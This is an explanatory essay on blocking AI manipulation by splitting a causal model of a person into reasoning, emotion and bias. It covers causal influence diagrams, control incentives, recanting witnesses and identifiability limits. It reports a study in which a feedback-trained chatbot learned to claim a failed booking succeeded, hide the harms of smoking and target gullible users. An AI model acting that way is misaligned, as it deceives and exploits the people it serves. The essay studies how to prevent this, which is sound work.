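# Splitting a Model of the Human into Reasoning, Emotion and Bias to Block AI Manipulation

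## How could blocking causal paths through a person keep an AI from manipulating them?

AI systems that recommend, advise or remind people are often trained on how those people respond. The developer rewards the system for clicks, bookings or favourable ratings, and manipulating people is one way to get more of them. Path-specific objectives are a remedy proposed in AI safety research. The developer draws a causal model of the system and the person, marks certain paths from the system's action to its reward as off limits, and trains the system as though its action had no effect along those paths.

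The developer chooses which causal paths to block. One option is to block every path through the person's preferences. A more ambitious option splits the model of the person into perception, the weighing of evidence, emotion, and mental shortcuts such as going along with a default or an authority. The system then gets credit for influence through the weighing of evidence, but not through fear or bias. This option relies on both the mathematics of causation and a psychological model of the mind, so it works only if both are sound.

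### Why rewarding behaviour favours changing people

A recommender that earns reward whenever a user clicks can earn more by finding posts that suit the user's present tastes, or by turning the user into someone who clicks more often or more predictably. The click count doesn't distinguish the two. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, changes the state of the world to raise the reward, and that for a recommender the state of the world is the user's brain.

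Two papers illustrate how a recommender might do this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that an emotional user may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong feelings could raise the click rate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender that steers users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it. Neither paper measured such an effect.

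Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the experiment with simulated users. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, talk to language models that played users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They updated the chatbot on the best and worst conversations, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The original chatbot behaved well in almost every scenario, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

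In one scenario, the user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower if it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In another scenario, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the reward came only after the user's behavior had changed. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences.

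A third scenario resembled therapy. The researchers gave some users a background that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and had those users reward it for encouraging their worst impulses. Even when such users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to pick them out from cues in their background and to treat everyone else properly. The researchers wrote the feedback rules themselves, and they call the smoking set-up unrealistic, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people give exploitable feedback. It does show that a chatbot will learn through ordinary training to find such people if they are there, even if no developer intends it.

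### Causal influence diagrams and the test for a control incentive

Spotting this kind of problem before training requires a model of what causes what. A structural causal model is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a function for each variable that determines its value from its causes and a chance term. The chance terms are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. $Y_x$ is the value $Y$ takes when an intervention sets $X$ to $x$.

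These hypotheticals can be nested, and the method depends on this nesting. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision $L$ affects students' test results $T$ both directly and through attendance $A$. If the lecture is not online, the model can be used to calculate what attendance would have been if it were, and then what the test results would be with that attendance but the lecture still not online. The result, written $T_{A_l}$, isolates the effect that putting the lecture online has through attendance. The model assigns this a value even though no lecturer could arrange the situation.

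A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal model. Some nodes are decisions, which have no function to set their values until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Others are utility nodes, the quantities that training maximises. The recommender decides which posts to show. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's later opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks.

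An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable (a control incentive, for short) when changing that variable is a means of changing its reward. Everitt and colleagues define it with a nested hypothetical. Write $D$ for the decision, $U$ for total utility and $pa_D$ for what the agent observes. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

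$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid pa_D]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid pa_D].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its best policy. The left-hand side is the utility it expects from the same policy when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its expected utility.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea more simply in a piece for the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers apply these diagrams to AI safety. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, there is a control incentive on $X$. In their example, Mr Jones is deciding whether to run his sprinkler. He has a control incentive on the greenness of the grass but not on the weather, because the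 sprinkler doesn't affect the weather, even though it matters to his lawn and he would gladly control it.

A theorem lets us identify where control incentives are possible from the graph alone, without computing the expectations. A diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect $X$ or $X$ can't affect utility, so the two sides of the inequality are equal whatever the functions are. To prove that such a path is enough to allow an incentive, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which every variable on the path copies the value of the one before it, so the agent's reward depends entirely on what it does to $X$.

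In the recommender's diagram, a path runs from posts to the user's later opinions to clicks, so the recommender could have a control incentive on those opinions. It can't have one on the user's original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from the posts. The test shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. An agent may also fail to act on an incentive it has, and Carroll and colleagues list limited data, too little training and low capacity among the reasons. They also point out that a recommender can't get anyone addicted in a single step, so a system that optimises over many steps has more opportunities to manipulate users.

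Later work has used the same test for other purposes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) analyses what it means for an agent to intend an outcome and proves that intention requires a directed path of this kind, so cutting the path also rules out intentional influence in that sense. *MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method that optimises one step at a time and uses an approval signal in place of later consequences. The *MONA* agent has control incentives only on the state and rewards of the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has them on all later states and rewards.

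### Delicate states and the default action

A designer could cut the path from posts to opinions to clicks at either link. Posts will go on shaping opinions whatever the designer does, so the link to cut is the one from opinions to reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase its reward. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, so they propose training the click model on posts that users see one at a time.

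Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this fix into a general method. They use the term "delicate state" for the part of the world that needs protecting because it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Designers should not specify which beliefs a recommender ought to promote, and a system that set out to shift those beliefs could do damage. For other states, such as the market price of an asset, the law may forbid writing a reward. The state may also be the mechanism that computes the reward, in which case an agent that altered it would also disable the penalty for altering it.

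Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes things safe only if the state is also stable, which the paper defines as being unlikely to be harmed by influence that isn't aimed at it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it all day or uses it as a mallet. It also gives an example from computer security, where making users type out a sentence before deleting a repository prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. The method suits settings like this, where accidents are unlikely and deliberate harm is easy.

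Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable, since most people manage to think for themselves while influences pull them in many directions. They concede that one counterexample can disprove stability and that nothing can fully prove it. They also cite a problem that Armstrong and Gorman raised in *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021). If a delicate state carries information about the agent's utility, the agent may influence that state systematically without any incentive to do so. For example, the most interesting post for a given user might also be the one that radicalises them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adopts a broader notion of incentive for this sort of reason. An agent rewarded only for acting at random would have no use for the user's preferences, but its actions would still change them.

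The objective itself works by substitution. Call the agent's action $a$, the delicate variable $Z$, and pick a default action $\bar a$ for comparison. The agent's score for $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a)=\mathcal{U}(a,\;Z_{\bar a}),$$

which is the utility computed as if the delicate variable had the value it would take under the default action, while everything else responds to what the agent really does. In the paper's own notation this is $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}$, where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps. To get the score, a developer first simulates the default action and notes the resulting value of $Z$. The developer then simulates the candidate action with $Z$ pinned to that value, and trains on the utility that comes out. Since $Z$ no longer depends on $a$, the graph behind the score has no directed path from the action to $Z$. By the theorem,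 an agent that is optimal for this score has no control incentive on $Z$.

The method then depends on the default chosen for $Z$, and Farquhar and colleagues discuss three ways to set it. The most principled is to choose a trustworthy policy and simulate how $Z$ would develop under it. Where that is too hard, a developer can write a rule for how $Z$ tends to evolve by itself. The crudest method freezes $Z$ at its present value. In every case, the default must not depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

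A toy problem in the paper shows how such an agent behaves. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. When the person's position is the delicate variable, frozen at its present value, the agent's calculation keeps the person on the path even after a push. Pushing therefore no longer appears to open the short path, and the agent takes the long one for 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

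That last detail separates the method from a penalty on change. An agent penalised for altering someone's preferences has a reason to stop those preferences from developing on their own. The path-specific agent gains nothing by either moving the delicate variable or holding it still. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the agent as choosing while "imagining that it cannot influence" the variable, although it can. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive, say by taking away a system's power to affect people, and hiding it by optimising against an inaccurate causal model. This method hides the incentive, so the agent still affects the person in ways that its score leaves out. In a simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues tested, users' tastes still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training.

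### Why blocking the whole person goes too far

The cautious choice would be to count every part of a person as delicate. If $Z$ covers everything that happens inside the user between reading a message and acting on it, the system will have no incentive to alter anything in the user's head.

Blocking every causal path through a person also removes the AI's incentive to influence that person in useful ways. An app that reminds people about medical appointments affects bookings only through the people who read its messages. If its reward is calculated as though those people were in the state a default reminder would have left them in, they book exactly as often whatever the app writes. A clear explanation of the risks then scores the same as gibberish, so training cannot favor better messages. A tutoring program rewarded for exam results has the same problem, because teaching consists of changing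 what is in the pupil's head.

The recommender escaped this because its designers had already divided the user in two, though they didn't emphasize it. They treated opinions or preferences as delicate and left open the arrow that runs straight from posts to clicks. That arrow also passes through a person, who has to see the post, understand it and find it interesting, but the diagram leaves out those steps. This works tolerably for a recommender, whose job is to serve tastes that people already have. When a system's job is to inform people, its good and bad influences are both changes to the person, and a single node for "the user's opinions" doesn't separate them.

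On one definition, manipulation is influence that is both intentional and covert. The Causal Incentives Working Group observed that content recommenders can meet this definition, because training typically pushes them to influence the user by any available means, including covert ones such as appeals to the user's biases and emotions. Blocking the causal path through the user's preferences removes all deliberate influence on those preferences, including open influence. The group's observation suggests dividing the model of the human elsewhere, to remove only deliberate influence that is also covert.

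That remedy needs a definition of "covert", and a reader soon challenged the group on it. The reader objected that anything might appeal to the biases of the wrong person, and asked how one could distinguish covert influence from other influence without relying on taste or social convention. Tom Everitt, a member of the group, answered that nobody trains a recommender either to be covert or to avoid being covert, so it may use covert means if they are the easiest path to reward. He later explained that the kind of manipulation at issue was bypassing a person's rational deliberation, which was roughly what he meant by covert influence.

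The reader also proposed thinking of a person as having a membrane, as a bacterium does, and counting as manipulation any influence that gets in without passing through the membrane's own channels. Everitt allowed that this might be possible but doubted that it would add much. The membrane is hard to define because a covert appeal and an honest argument both enter through the eyes and ears, yet only the covert appeal should count as having slipped past it. Any version of the idea faces this difficulty and has to draw the dividing line somewhere further in than the senses.

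Everitt's gloss also departs from the everyday sense of the word. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them. Influence can bypass deliberation without being covert in this sense. Someone can know that a charity's photograph is there to make them feel guilty, and still feel guilty and donate, perhaps with little deliberation. A system could also quietly select which accurate facts a person sees, and the person could weigh each of them with care. A model that splits the mind into reasoning, emotion and bias captures the bypassed deliberation in the first case but doesn't address the concealment in the second.

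Some critics dispute the definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses deliberation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) grants that this definition handles many standard cases, such as a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into a donation. But people who take another person's word for something don't consciously deliberate either, and they are rarely being manipulated. The same is true of people who follow simple rules of thumb, such as preferring the option they recognise. On this view, the definition wrongly counts some ordinary influence as manipulation and also misses some real cases. A training objective based on it would include both kinds of error.

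### The person as several nodes

Combining Everitt's gloss with the path-specific objective gives a more detailed graph. The system's decision is a message, and an arrow leads from it to perception, which covers what the user notices and takes in. Three arrows lead from perception. One goes to evidence appraisal, $E$, the user's weighing of the reasons and facts on offer. Another goes to an emotion, in this example fear, $F$. The third goes to heuristic cues, $H$, such as a ticked box or a white coat, which people respond to without examining the case. All three have arrows into the user's choice, which determines the reward.

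The route through $E$ is the evidence path, and the routes through $F$ and $H$ are the affect path and the heuristic path. An ordinary objective scores a message $m$ by the choice it produces through all three at once. The split objective lets $E$ respond to the message and pins $F$ and $H$ to the values they would take under a default message $\bar m$:

$$\text{score}(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,U\big(E_m,\;F_{\bar m},\;H_{\bar m}\big)\big].$$

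Fear and heuristic cues together take the place of the delicate variable in the earlier formula. By the graphical test, the system keeps its incentive to inform, because a directed path still leads from the message through appraisal to the reward. Cutting the arrows into fear and heuristic cues leaves no path through either, which removes the control incentives on them.

Perception lies upstream of both the approved path and the blocked ones, so the developer can't fix it at its default value without also blocking the evidence. The calculation therefore uses two values of perception. The value that the real message would produce feeds into appraisal, and the value that the default message would produce feeds into fear. Whether data could ever determine a quantity calculated this way depends on what the mental variables are like.

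An invented example with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. A health app earns reward when a user books a screening appointment. Leave heuristic cues aside, let $E$ and $F$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose that the chance of a booking is

$$P(\text{book}) = 0.2 + 0.3E + 0.4F.$$

The app chooses among three messages. The default is a plain reminder, which gives the user no new evidence and causes no fear. The second gives statistics on how much screening reduces the risk of dying from the disease, which the user evaluates calmly. The third tells a frightening story about one patient but gives no evidence about the user's own risk.

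| Message | $E$ | $F$ | Real chance of booking | Score with affect path blocked | Score with whole person blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder (default) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Statistics | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Frightening story | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary agent maximises the real chance of a booking, so it sends the story, which gives a chance of 0.6. If it still sends the story but fear takes the value it would have had with the statistics, which is 0, the chance of a booking falls to 0.2. The agent's effect on fear therefore changes its reward, so by definition it has a control incentive on fear.

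To block the affect path, the developer computes each score with $F$ held at 0, its value under the plain reminder. The story then scores $0.2 + 0.3\times 0 + 0.4\times 0 = 0.2$, the same as the reminder. The statistics score $0.2 + 0.3\times 1 + 0.4\times 0 = 0.5$, so the agent sends them. The last column shows the blunter method described earlier, which holds the whole person at the default. All three messages then score 0.2, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

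With this change, bookings drop from 60 to 50 per hundred users, and if screening saves lives, some of the ten who stayed away may be worse off. The ice-cream agent also gave up reward. Farquhar and colleagues deny that this is a mistake, since the method is for cases where the reward leaves out something people care about. Before drawing the graph, the developer has to decide whether an informed choice is worth ten missed screenings per hundred users, which is a moral question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

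Blocking the affect path makes the agent indifferent to causing fear, which is weaker than making it avoid causing fear. A fourth message shows the difference. Suppose the app could send the statistics and the frightening story together, so that $E=1$ and $F=1$. The real chance of a booking would be 0.9, but with the affect path blocked, the combined message scores 0.5, the same as the statistics alone. The agent has no reason to add the story or leave it out, so its choice will depend on accidents of training. This indifference is harmless if there is stability, meaning that unintended fright rarely hurts anyone. Otherwise, the developer also needs a penalty or a rule.

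The choice of default can also matter, although it doesn't with this formula. If the default were a frightening message, $F$ would be held at 1 and every score would rise by 0.4, leaving the order unchanged. But if frightened people take in statistics badly, the formula gains a term of $-0.4EF$. With a calm default, the statistics still score highest, at 0.5 to 0.2. With a frightening default, they score $0.2+0.3+0.4-0.4=0.5$, while the story and the default score 0.6, so the agent drops the statistics. The agent may use the same path in both cases, but the developer's choice of which state of mind counts as normal has changed the message.

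All of these scores assume that someone knows the formula. The app's records would show that about 60 in every hundred people booked after the frightening story, but not why. The 0.2 in the story's row is the booking rate among people who have read the story but are as calm as if they had received the plain reminder. The app can't measure that rate because it will never have a user like that.

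## What must the mental variables be like for a blocked path to mean anything?

The booking rate that the app can't measure has to be calculated from a model of the user. The result is meaningful only if fear and appraisal can change separately and some data give evidence of how much each contributed to a booking.

### Changing one variable must leave the others alone

When the developer holds fear at its calm value, the calculation still uses the old functions for appraisal and choice. It therefore assumes modularity, meaning that each variable's function stays the same when something changes another variable.

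Modularity allows emotion and reasoning to affect each other. Fear can strongly affect appraisal, as long as the graph has an arrow from fear to appraisal and the function that determines appraisal stays fixed. A problem arises if "fear" is only a label for a pattern in the person's whole state, such as a racing heart, narrowed attention and an expectation of harm. A sedative, a joke and a reassuring fact could each reduce a frightened reader's fear to 0. But the sedated reader takes in less, the amused one stops taking the message seriously, and the reassured one now thinks the disease is less likely. How the reader weighs the statistics then depends on what lowered the fear, which the formula doesn't include.

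Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, treat a hypothetical as well defined when there is reasonable agreement about the intervention that would bring it about. People broadly agree on what it would take for a smoker not to have smoked. It is much less clear what it would take for someone to read a frightening story, understand all of it and stay calm, and an experimenter who tries to change one emotion may well change other things too. Farquhar and colleagues list a version of this problem among the limits of their method, since somebody has to define the nodes of the graph and it is unclear how to divide reality into nodes in real settings.

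The proposal to give the person a membrane has the same problem. Formally, the membrane is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all influence between a system and its surroundings. Manipulation would be an arrow from the surroundings to the person's interior that bypasses the blanket. The reader who proposed this counted both the skin and a person's interpretation of what they perceive as parts of the blanket, and granted that real blankets leak. To answer Everitt's doubts, someone would have to find a variable that honest arguments pass through and covert appeals bypass. In the split graph, the obvious candidate is evidence appraisal, so the developer would still have to define appraisal.

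Another critic of path-specific objectives accepts that they could work in principle but doubts that beliefs can be divided the way the method requires. It needs a safe part and a delicate part, and a way to compute the reward from both, so that the developer can hold one of them fixed. The recommender simulation of Farquhar and colleagues had such a division, with users' preferences as the delicate part and their loyalty to the service as the safe part. The critic suspects that beliefs in general depend on each other too much for this. For instance, someone's belief that screening saves lives depends on how far they trust the clinic. If the developer holds trust fixed and lets other beliefs respond, the model may describe a person who has just learned that the clinic falsified its results but trusts it as much as before.

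The method can still work when parts of the mind affect each other, because a graph can represent this coupling with more arrows. But each arrow between an approved part and a blocked part makes it more likely that approved and blocked paths share a variable, which causes a separate problem.

### Perception as a recanting witness

Suppose a researcher wants the effect of $X$ on $Y$ along some paths, with the other paths blocked. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that no experiment can determine this effect if the graph contains a variable $W$ with three features:

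- an open path leads from $X$ to $W$
- an open path leads from $W$ to $Y$
- a blocked path also leads from $W$ to $Y$.

The result holds for every possible combination of experiments on the variables in the graph. If no such $W$ exists and the chance terms are independent, experiments can determine the effect. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with a stray "no" that reverses the condition.) $W$ is called a recanting witness because the calculation treats it as though $X$ had one value along the open path and another along the blocked one, like a witness who changes their story.

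Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. The question of how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it has no answer, because pneumonia is a recanting witness. It affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

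In the split model of a person, perception plays the same role as pneumonia, because it feeds both the open path through appraisal and the blocked path through fear. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition as a rule that each arrow out of the treatment may carry only one value of the treatment. The split objective breaks this rule because only one arrow leaves the message, and it would have to carry both the real message and the default.

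The proof works by constructing two models that agree on every experiment but disagree about the path effect. The same construction fits the health app, again with invented numbers. Two thirds of users read a short default message and one third read a long one. Two models of the users both fit these figures:

| Group (a third of users each) | Model A, short message | Model A, long message | Model B, short message | Model B, long message |
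|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | skips | reads | reads | reads |
| Second | reads | skips | reads | skips |
| Third | reads | skips | skips | skips |

Suppose that anyone who reads either message both takes in its facts and becomes afraid, so that $E=F=1$, and that both stay at 0 for anyone who skips it. Take the earlier variant of the booking formula for people who take in facts badly when frightened, $0.2+0.3E+0.4F-0.4EF$. To score the long message, the developer takes $E$ from each user's response to the long message and $F$ from the same user's response to the short one. On average $E$ is 1/3 and $F$ is 2/3 in both models. But the score also depends on the share of users who would read both messages, which is zero in model A and one third in model B:

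$$\text{score}=0.2+0.3\times\tfrac13+0.4\times\tfrac23-0.4\times P(\text{reads both}).$$

That gives 0.57 in model A and 0.43 in model B. If another message scores 0.5 in both, which message the app should send depends on the model. Sending both messages to the same people wouldn't settle which to send, because reading the first changes people before they read the second.

The problem disappears in some special cases. The only quantity experiments can't measure is the joint probability of the witness's two values, which is known if the message alone determines what people perceive. This would be true if "perception" meant the words on the screen, but what users notice and take in also varies with their attention and mood. Linear models are another exception, as Avin and colleagues point out. Without the term $-0.4EF$ in the formula, both models give 0.57, because the score then depends only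 on averages.

A developer might also try to divide the message itself. Avin and colleagues show that every path effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the cause. The app's message would therefore need one arrow for its facts and another for its tone, each leading to its own perception. Robins and Richardson discuss a similar example from Pearl, in which the nicotine in cigarettes raises blood pressure while the other contents cause heart attacks in other ways. The effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is then the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes, which somebody could make and test. The app's equivalent is a message with the new facts in the old tone, which it could send.

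They also imagine a harder case, in which nicotine is the only harmful ingredient and acts on identical receptors in the neck, where it raises blood pressure, and in the heart. Separating the two effects would require building a tiny cage around the cells in the neck and modifying the nicotine so that only the cigarette's nicotine is kept out. Many messages resemble this case more than the first. For example, if a test result frightens someone because of what it reveals, the same words both inform and frighten them.

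There may be a recanting witness even when a message divides neatly. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the theorem to groups of variables that share hidden causes. If tiredness affects both how well users absorb facts and how strongly they react to tone, and nobody measures it, the two perceptions together act as a recanting witness.

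Path-specific objectives had this problem before anyone proposed splitting the model of the human. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't determine the effects their method uses, except for effects within a single time step. In their general graph, the non-delicate state after the agent's first action is a witness because it affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state.

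### What a simulated person can supply

Farquhar and colleagues propose computing the objective in simulation. The developer writes the simulated person's functions and chance terms, so can run that person twice with the same chance terms, once on each message. The developer can then feed one of the two resulting perceptions into appraisal and the other into fear.

For real people, an assumption has to replace the second run. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains that independent chance terms for the different variables are not enough, because the difficulty concerns two values of the same variable, one under each message. One stronger assumption is that a person's responses to the two messages are statistically independent. In the example above, $1/3\times 2/3=2/9$ of users would then read both, and the long message would score 0.48. Another is rank preservation,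 under which the people most likely to read one message are also the most likely to read the other. Everyone who reads the long message would then also read the short one, and the score would be 0.43. Robins and Richardson call assumptions of this sort untestable, and no experiment could distinguish between the two in this example.

A simulator trained on records of real users has the same problem. Models A and B would both reproduce the records perfectly, so a developer who happened to build one would get a definite score without any warning that the other was possible. If a language model plays the user, the score can depend on how the software turns random numbers into words, which has nothing to do with psychology. The developer can honestly report only bounds, and here the data allow any score from 0.43 to 0.57.

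A recent approach replaces the witness with a stand-in that can be studied in experiments, called a recanting twin. Instead of a user's own response to the default message, the calculation uses a random draw from the responses of similar users. In the example, this again gives 0.48. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares the results with those from the true witness. The two match exactly in linear models with no interaction between the witness and the later variable, and they have the same sign if the path affects everyone in the same direction.

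Le and colleagues then simulated four scenarios, with 320 settings in all, in which effects were non-linear and differed in direction from person to person. The two calculations gave a path's effect opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the scenario, and differed on which path mattered more in 15% to 56%. The results depended heavily on the correlation between the witness's two values, which nobody can observe. For the app, a wrong sign could mean rewarding a message whose effect through appraisal is to put users off.

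### When fear makes people read

Fear can itself become a recanting witness if it affects appraisal. Suppose that calm users read only half of the statistics they receive, while frightened users read all of them. Let $S$ be 1 if the message contains the statistics and 0 otherwise, and let

$$E=\frac{S(1+F)}{2}.$$

The chance of a booking is $0.2+0.3E+0.4F$, as in the original example. The developer could cut only the arrow from fear to choice, on the grounds that this is where fear replaces judgement, or cut every path through fear, including the one through reading.

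| Message | $S$ | $F$ | Real chance of booking | Score with only the arrow from fear to choice cut | Score with every path through fear cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder (default) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Statistics | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Frightening story | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Statistics and story | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If only the arrow from fear to choice is cut, the combined message still gets full credit for the reading that fear produced, so it scores $0.2+0.3\times1=0.5$. The statistics alone score $0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.35$. Training therefore rewards the agent for frightening the user, even though the developer has blocked fear's direct effect on the choice. The graphical test for a control incentive detects this, because a directed path still runs from the message through fear and appraisal to the reward. The calculation also gives fear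 two values at once, 1 for reading and 0 for choosing. This works here only because the message alone determines fear.

Cutting every path through fear removes the system's incentive to frighten people. The developer recomputes appraisal for a calm reader, who reads half of the statistics, and the combined message scores 0.35, the same as the statistics alone. Some people would object that fear helped users here by getting them to read accurate information. A developer who agrees can keep the path through reading open, but the system then has an incentive to frighten people.

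The stricter rule uses only one value of fear, so fear is no longer a recanting witness, although perception still is. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies an effect of the same form, in which a treatment acts through a later variable while an earlier one stays at its untreated value. Estimating this effect still requires demanding assumptions. Every kind of user must have some chance of receiving each message, no unmeasured factor may confound the relevant variables, and certain variables must be independent across hypothetical situations that can never occur together. Robins and Richardson construct a biological case in which an assumption like the last one fails, and the resulting estimate of the direct effect is wrong even though the model correctly predicts every experiment on its variables.

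Fear could also make people read less carefully, though what it actually does is a question for psychology. Suppose frightened users absorb only half of the statistics and calm users absorb all of them. If we cut only the arrow from fear to choice, the statistics alone score 0.5 and the combined message scores 0.35. The agent now has an incentive to keep users calm and to soothe those who are already worried. This is still an incentive to control their emotions, even though it sounds better.

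### Behaviour does not reveal the split

A developer who has settled on a graph still needs to find out how much each path contributes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to make a related separation. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The person's policy, meaning what they do in every situation, is $\pi=p(R)$. The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

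Observing the person more doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of what they would do in every situation. Three explanations always fit the person's behavior: they want nothing and act as they do regardless, they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, or they are perfectly anti-rational and hate everything they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out these absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually would. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a program for the person's behaviour, any of the three absurd explanations needs only a few more lines, so all three are among the simplest that fit. Preferring simplicity also doesn't help us choose between a sensible explanation and one that reverses both the reward and the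 planner's response to it, because the two programs are about equally long.

They also argue, without proof, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The accepted explanation also depends on who is judging. They cite experiments on a puzzle about gambles in which people disagreed about the rational choice, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

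The theorem separates goals from the process that pursues them, whereas the split objective has to separate reasoning from emotion and bias within that process, but the same argument applies. Suppose the app knows the exact booking rate for every possible message. One model can attribute the whole effect of each message to appraisal and none to fear, and another can do the reverse. Both predict every booking rate correctly. In the original screening example, the agent didn't send the frightening story because the formula attributed the story's extra bookings to fear. If the story had instead persuaded people by teaching them something about the disease, it would have scored 0.6, more than the statistics, and the agent would have sent it.

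The theorem depends on allowing any planner. A psychological theory that restricts how fear and appraisal can work would rule out many rival models. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of solution. People often agree about each other's biases, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A developer could build some of them into the model, but the split would then depend on somebody's view of what counts as good reasoning, which the data couldn't disprove.

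Information from inside the person might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want to win and think her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and judge from his manner that he has the better hand. Seeing that her decision procedure calculated the odds from the cards would favour the first explanation, but only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest. The same condition applies to a questionnaire item labelled "fear" or a brain signal labelled "deliberation". Farquhar and colleagues note that their method needs at least partial observation of the delicate state, which is hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

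An appendix to the same paper applies the formalism to advertising. A system that shows people manipulative adverts may infer from their purchases that they like the products. Given what people actually want, the system could distinguish informative adverts from manipulative ones by checking whether people then acted against their own wants. But by the theorem, behaviour doesn't reveal those wants. The test also has no default message to compare against, so failing to make someone perfectly rational would count as overriding their preferences.

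### What an approximate split can still do

Farquhar and colleagues answer part of this well. They accept that estimates of a path-specific effect will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that even a bad estimate removes the control incentive on the delicate state. The pinned value may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose the developer cuts every path through fear in the example where fear makes people read, and mistakenly pins fear at 0.5 instead of 0. The statistics then score $0.2+0.3\times0.75+0.4\times0.5=0.625$ with or without the frightening story, so the agent still gains nothing from frightening anyone.

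That protects against a wrong value but not against a wrong graph. A developer who overlooks the effect of fear on reading will cut only the arrow from fear to choice, which leaves an incentive in place, though a smaller one. Adding the story to the statistics raises the real chance of a booking by 0.55, from 0.35 to 0.9, but raises the score by only 0.15. A penalty of 0.2 for frightening users would outweigh the 0.15 gain but not the 0.55 gain.

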